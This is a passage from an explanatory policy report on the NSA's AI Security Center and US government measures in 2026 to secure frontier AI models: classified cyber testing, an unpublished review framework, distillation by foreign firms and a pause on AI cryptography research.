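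The Center does not seem to have published this guidance by early December 2026, almost a year after enactment. Congress set no deadline, though the final report would have been due on September 14, 2026 under the House bill's timetable. The director may share the guidance at a classified level with recipients of his choice, so some companies could already have a version. The October 2026 practices on AI incidents don't replace this guidance, since NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for cases where an agent acts without instructions.

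Congress may return to the subject in an intelligence bill for the next fiscal year, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved in July 2026. The bill would "codify and expand" the Center's role. The Center has been in law since 2024, so the expansion is presumably the important part, but the committee's summary gives no details.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph also orders four officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The officials are the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA,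 who is to act "through the AI Security Center."

The memorandum puts none of the four in charge of the others. It directs agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies "when practicable," so a laboratory could still have to deal with several of them. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, among the senior officials who would do this work.

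The help on offer closely matches the weak points in the theft calculation. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and fund research that companies can't do alone. They may help vet employees, which addresses the risk of an insider taking weights on a portable drive, and help secure data centers' buildings and networks. They may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that military suppliers receive. All of this is optional for both the agencies and the companies.

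Trump gave the four officials 120 days, until October 3. It is unclear whether the partnerships existed by then. Another paragraph set the same deadline for a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, but those practices are for the government's own national security organizations.

The partnerships are also supposed to counter malicious distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. A few billion tokens take up only about ten gigabytes, one percent of the size of the file in the calculation, and they leave as ordinary answers to customers. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this, because the firms copied abilities without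 obtaining any weights.

### Whether laboratories can protect themselves

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that the laboratories compared their security with "random tech startups" rather than with major defense projects. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argued on November 30 that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility, "not a private business decision." The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes this case for models that companies have not yet released.

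The best argument for government help is that some defenses are beyond any company's ability. An AI company can encrypt its files and restrict access to them, but it has no foreign intelligence of its own and limited means of discovering that a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* predicts that close cooperation between AI companies and the national laboratories will make theft more costly.

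Leaving companies in charge of protecting their model weights has some advantages. They know their own systems and can change a defense in days. They also have a strong motive to prevent theft if the weights are most of what they own. The government is not always good at keeping its own secrets. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. A fixed legal standard might soon be out of date, and meeting it could slow research while foreign competitors carried on.

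Companies have a commercial motive to protect their weights, since losing them means losing sales. But much of the harm from a model without safeguards would fall on other people, so a company has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Competition adds to the problem, because a laboratory that pauses to rebuild its data centers falls behind one that doesn't. A later RAND report, on whether the government should promote stronger security among AI developers, names competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary commitments. Requiring stronger security at every American laboratory would remove this disadvantage among them, but not against foreign laboratories.

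Government help therefore seems well justified, but the case for requirements depends on how much companies are underspending on security, which outsiders can't easily measure. So far Washington has offered only help. The 2025 law makes collaboration voluntary, and even the House bill's sponsors specified that studying the government's role would not authorize regulation. The memorandum's partnerships are also voluntary, so the company with the weakest security could decline to join.

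## The NSA's dealings with AI companies

Paul Nakasone, who founded the Center, joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, four months after he left the NSA. OpenAI put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which it had set up two weeks earlier to advise the board. That September the committee, along with the full board, gained the authority to delay the release of a model.

OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity to protect its systems and to learn how AI could detect attacks quickly. The announcement described his career at the NSA and Cyber Command but did not mention the Center.

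Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth." OpenAI stores the private conversations of many millions of people, and the NSA bought records of Americans' internet connections from commercial brokers while Nakasone led it. He acknowledged the purchases in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, but said the records did not include the content of messages.

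Other critics objected to officials moving between government and industry. An official who hopes for a company job may treat the company leniently, and a former official can call old colleagues on its behalf. US law bars retired four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, but it lets them join a company's board. Nakasone's defenders replied that a company facing foreign intelligence services needs someone who has fought them. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him highly respected among security professionals.

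Nakasone's appointment and committee seat are documented, but his influence is harder to show. There is no public evidence that he gave OpenAI users' data to the NSA or steered government work to the company. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, while he was still at the NSA. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and a month later it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. None of those three had a former NSA director on its board, so Nakasone's seat is a weak explanation for OpenAI's contract. However, any advice he gave privately in the boardroom would not appear in the public record.

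### The Center's testing assignment of 2024

President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave the Center a role in testing AI models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the Center had 120 days to develop the capability to run rapid classified tests of how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

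Classified testing can use material that the Commerce Department could not show a company. For example, the Center could have a model attack a copy of a military network, or check whether the model rediscovers a hacking technique that the NSA keeps secret.

The deadline fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. No public document shows whether the Center met it. The assignment is no longer in force, because Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The new memorandum also named the Center as a partner in guarding companies' models. An executive order that Trump issued on June 2 gave the NSA's director a larger role in testing models but did not name the Center.

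### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Commerce Department was already expanding its own tests. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes this "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others, though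 it is slightly unclear whether the word means setting the threshold or judging each model against it. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company has no right to see why its model was or wasn't classed as covered.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks and hospitals on October 1, before a wider release. During development, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access from September 1, since the order allows access up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners." The company and the government can also choose those partners together. The order does not provide for officials to extend the 30 days or stop the October 1 release.

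The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it. But the clause limits only how officials may read Section 3, so the government kept its powers under other laws, and it soon used one of them.

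On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats this as a warning to the whole industry. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank's article does not attribute any of these actions to the NSA or its Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

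### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Most public information about its terms comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

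| | Executive order | Framework, according to anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who decides or reviews | NSA director makes the determination | Various officials conduct the review, not a single agency |
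| Conditions of access | "Appropriate" protections for secrets and intellectual property | Limited employee access, high-security storage, detailed logs |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |

If these accounts are right, the framework's definition is vaguer than the order's and may cover more than hacking. Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves a gap, but the government would have had little chance of enforcing secrecy or access rules once copies were circulating.

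On August 27, Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said the NSA wanted "access to all the models." He said the agency was talking with developers to carry out the White House's directive on voluntary testing, according to a Nextgov/FCW report cited in *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026). He did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Bennet's account does not mention the Center.

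Kosiba was also talking about acquiring AI for the NSA's own work. The agency might use a model on the developer's servers, run it in a government facility, or have it test the security of classified networks. As an examiner, the NSA needs to know how dangerous a new model is, but as a spy agency it would also value a month with a powerful hacking tool that few others have. The order allows limits on how the government may use a model during that month, but the public can't see whether the framework contains any.

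In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over the undisclosed framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

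### The cryptography episode

The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to take too long to solve. Someone who finds a shortcut may be able to read the data or forge a signature without stealing a key. In 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to search for such shortcuts.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article that names no sources, reports that AI companies began privately warning the government in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies later confirmed that they had reported specific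 weaknesses, but withheld the dates.

The NSA then asked companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research, according to several reports based on anonymous sources. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had suspended this research since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. The story's two sources said OpenAI had paused too. The New York Times had reported the requests to Anthropic and OpenAI on December 3. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes that account, in which the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

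On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The attack's publication does not disprove the reported pause, since Anthropic may have done the work earlier.

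On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director publicly announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if attacks are not yet practical but might become so before organizations replace their encryption. The agencies did not explain this, and the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how worried to be.

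On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm the alarm with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and were restricting their models' ability to help develop new attacks.

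The statement appears to object to a pause, though it did not mention one. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast that the government was right to take on decisions about how to conduct such research and "who sees what when."

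The anonymous sources in the Geo News story said the NSA was by then considering stricter rules. These might require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might give the NSA the first look at significant findings. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Formal clearance requirements would be the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

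The Center has no role in any account of the episode. On the NSA's web page for the December 2 statement, the Center's name appears only in the site menu. The Center may have helped with the contacts, since it was founded to work with AI companies, but the agency's code-breakers and code-makers are responsible for judging whether an encryption method is weak.

### The dispute over secret review

VandeHei also reported that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knows. He wrote that "the administration" had rejected or pulled back several, but did not specify an agency. His article does not name any of the models or mention the Center. The restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 show that the government has delayed or withdrawn models, but do not confirm that the NSA was responsible. If VandeHei is right, the agency is exercising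 a power that the June order did not give it, perhaps through requests that companies are reluctant to refuse.

He still called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking." He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Keeping the details of a mathematical weakness confidential could also make it harder for attackers to exploit it before banks and hospitals have changed their systems. Companies may report problems sooner if they trust officials to keep those problems confidential, and keeping tests secret prevents developers from training models to pass them.

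These are good reasons to hide the findings and test questions, but not the rules of review. Constantin (2026) objected in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge secret criteria. The government could publish who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing how any model performed.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while refusing the Democrats, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts when a president does so. The right-leaning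 Foundation for American Innovation has also criticized the government's approach. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary program had become involuntary preapproval.

Giving the NSA a first look at cryptographic findings would worsen the conflict between its spying and its defensive work, because the agency would have a reason to delay warnings about weaknesses its spies could use. In this case it publicly urged organizations to replace vulnerable encryption, and sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it would delay. But if a permanent rule gave the agency a first look, outsiders would not know about any warnings it withheld.

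Objections to slowing research are partly about foreign competition. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources in the Geo News story said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. Another source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

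The best argument for a pause is that a foreign state could steal American results instead of waiting for its own models to improve. A pause limits how much there is to steal, but it also leaves defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first. It doesn't give them much time either, because a competitor 90 days behind could find the same weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems to the new standards, which they expect to do in the first half of 2027.
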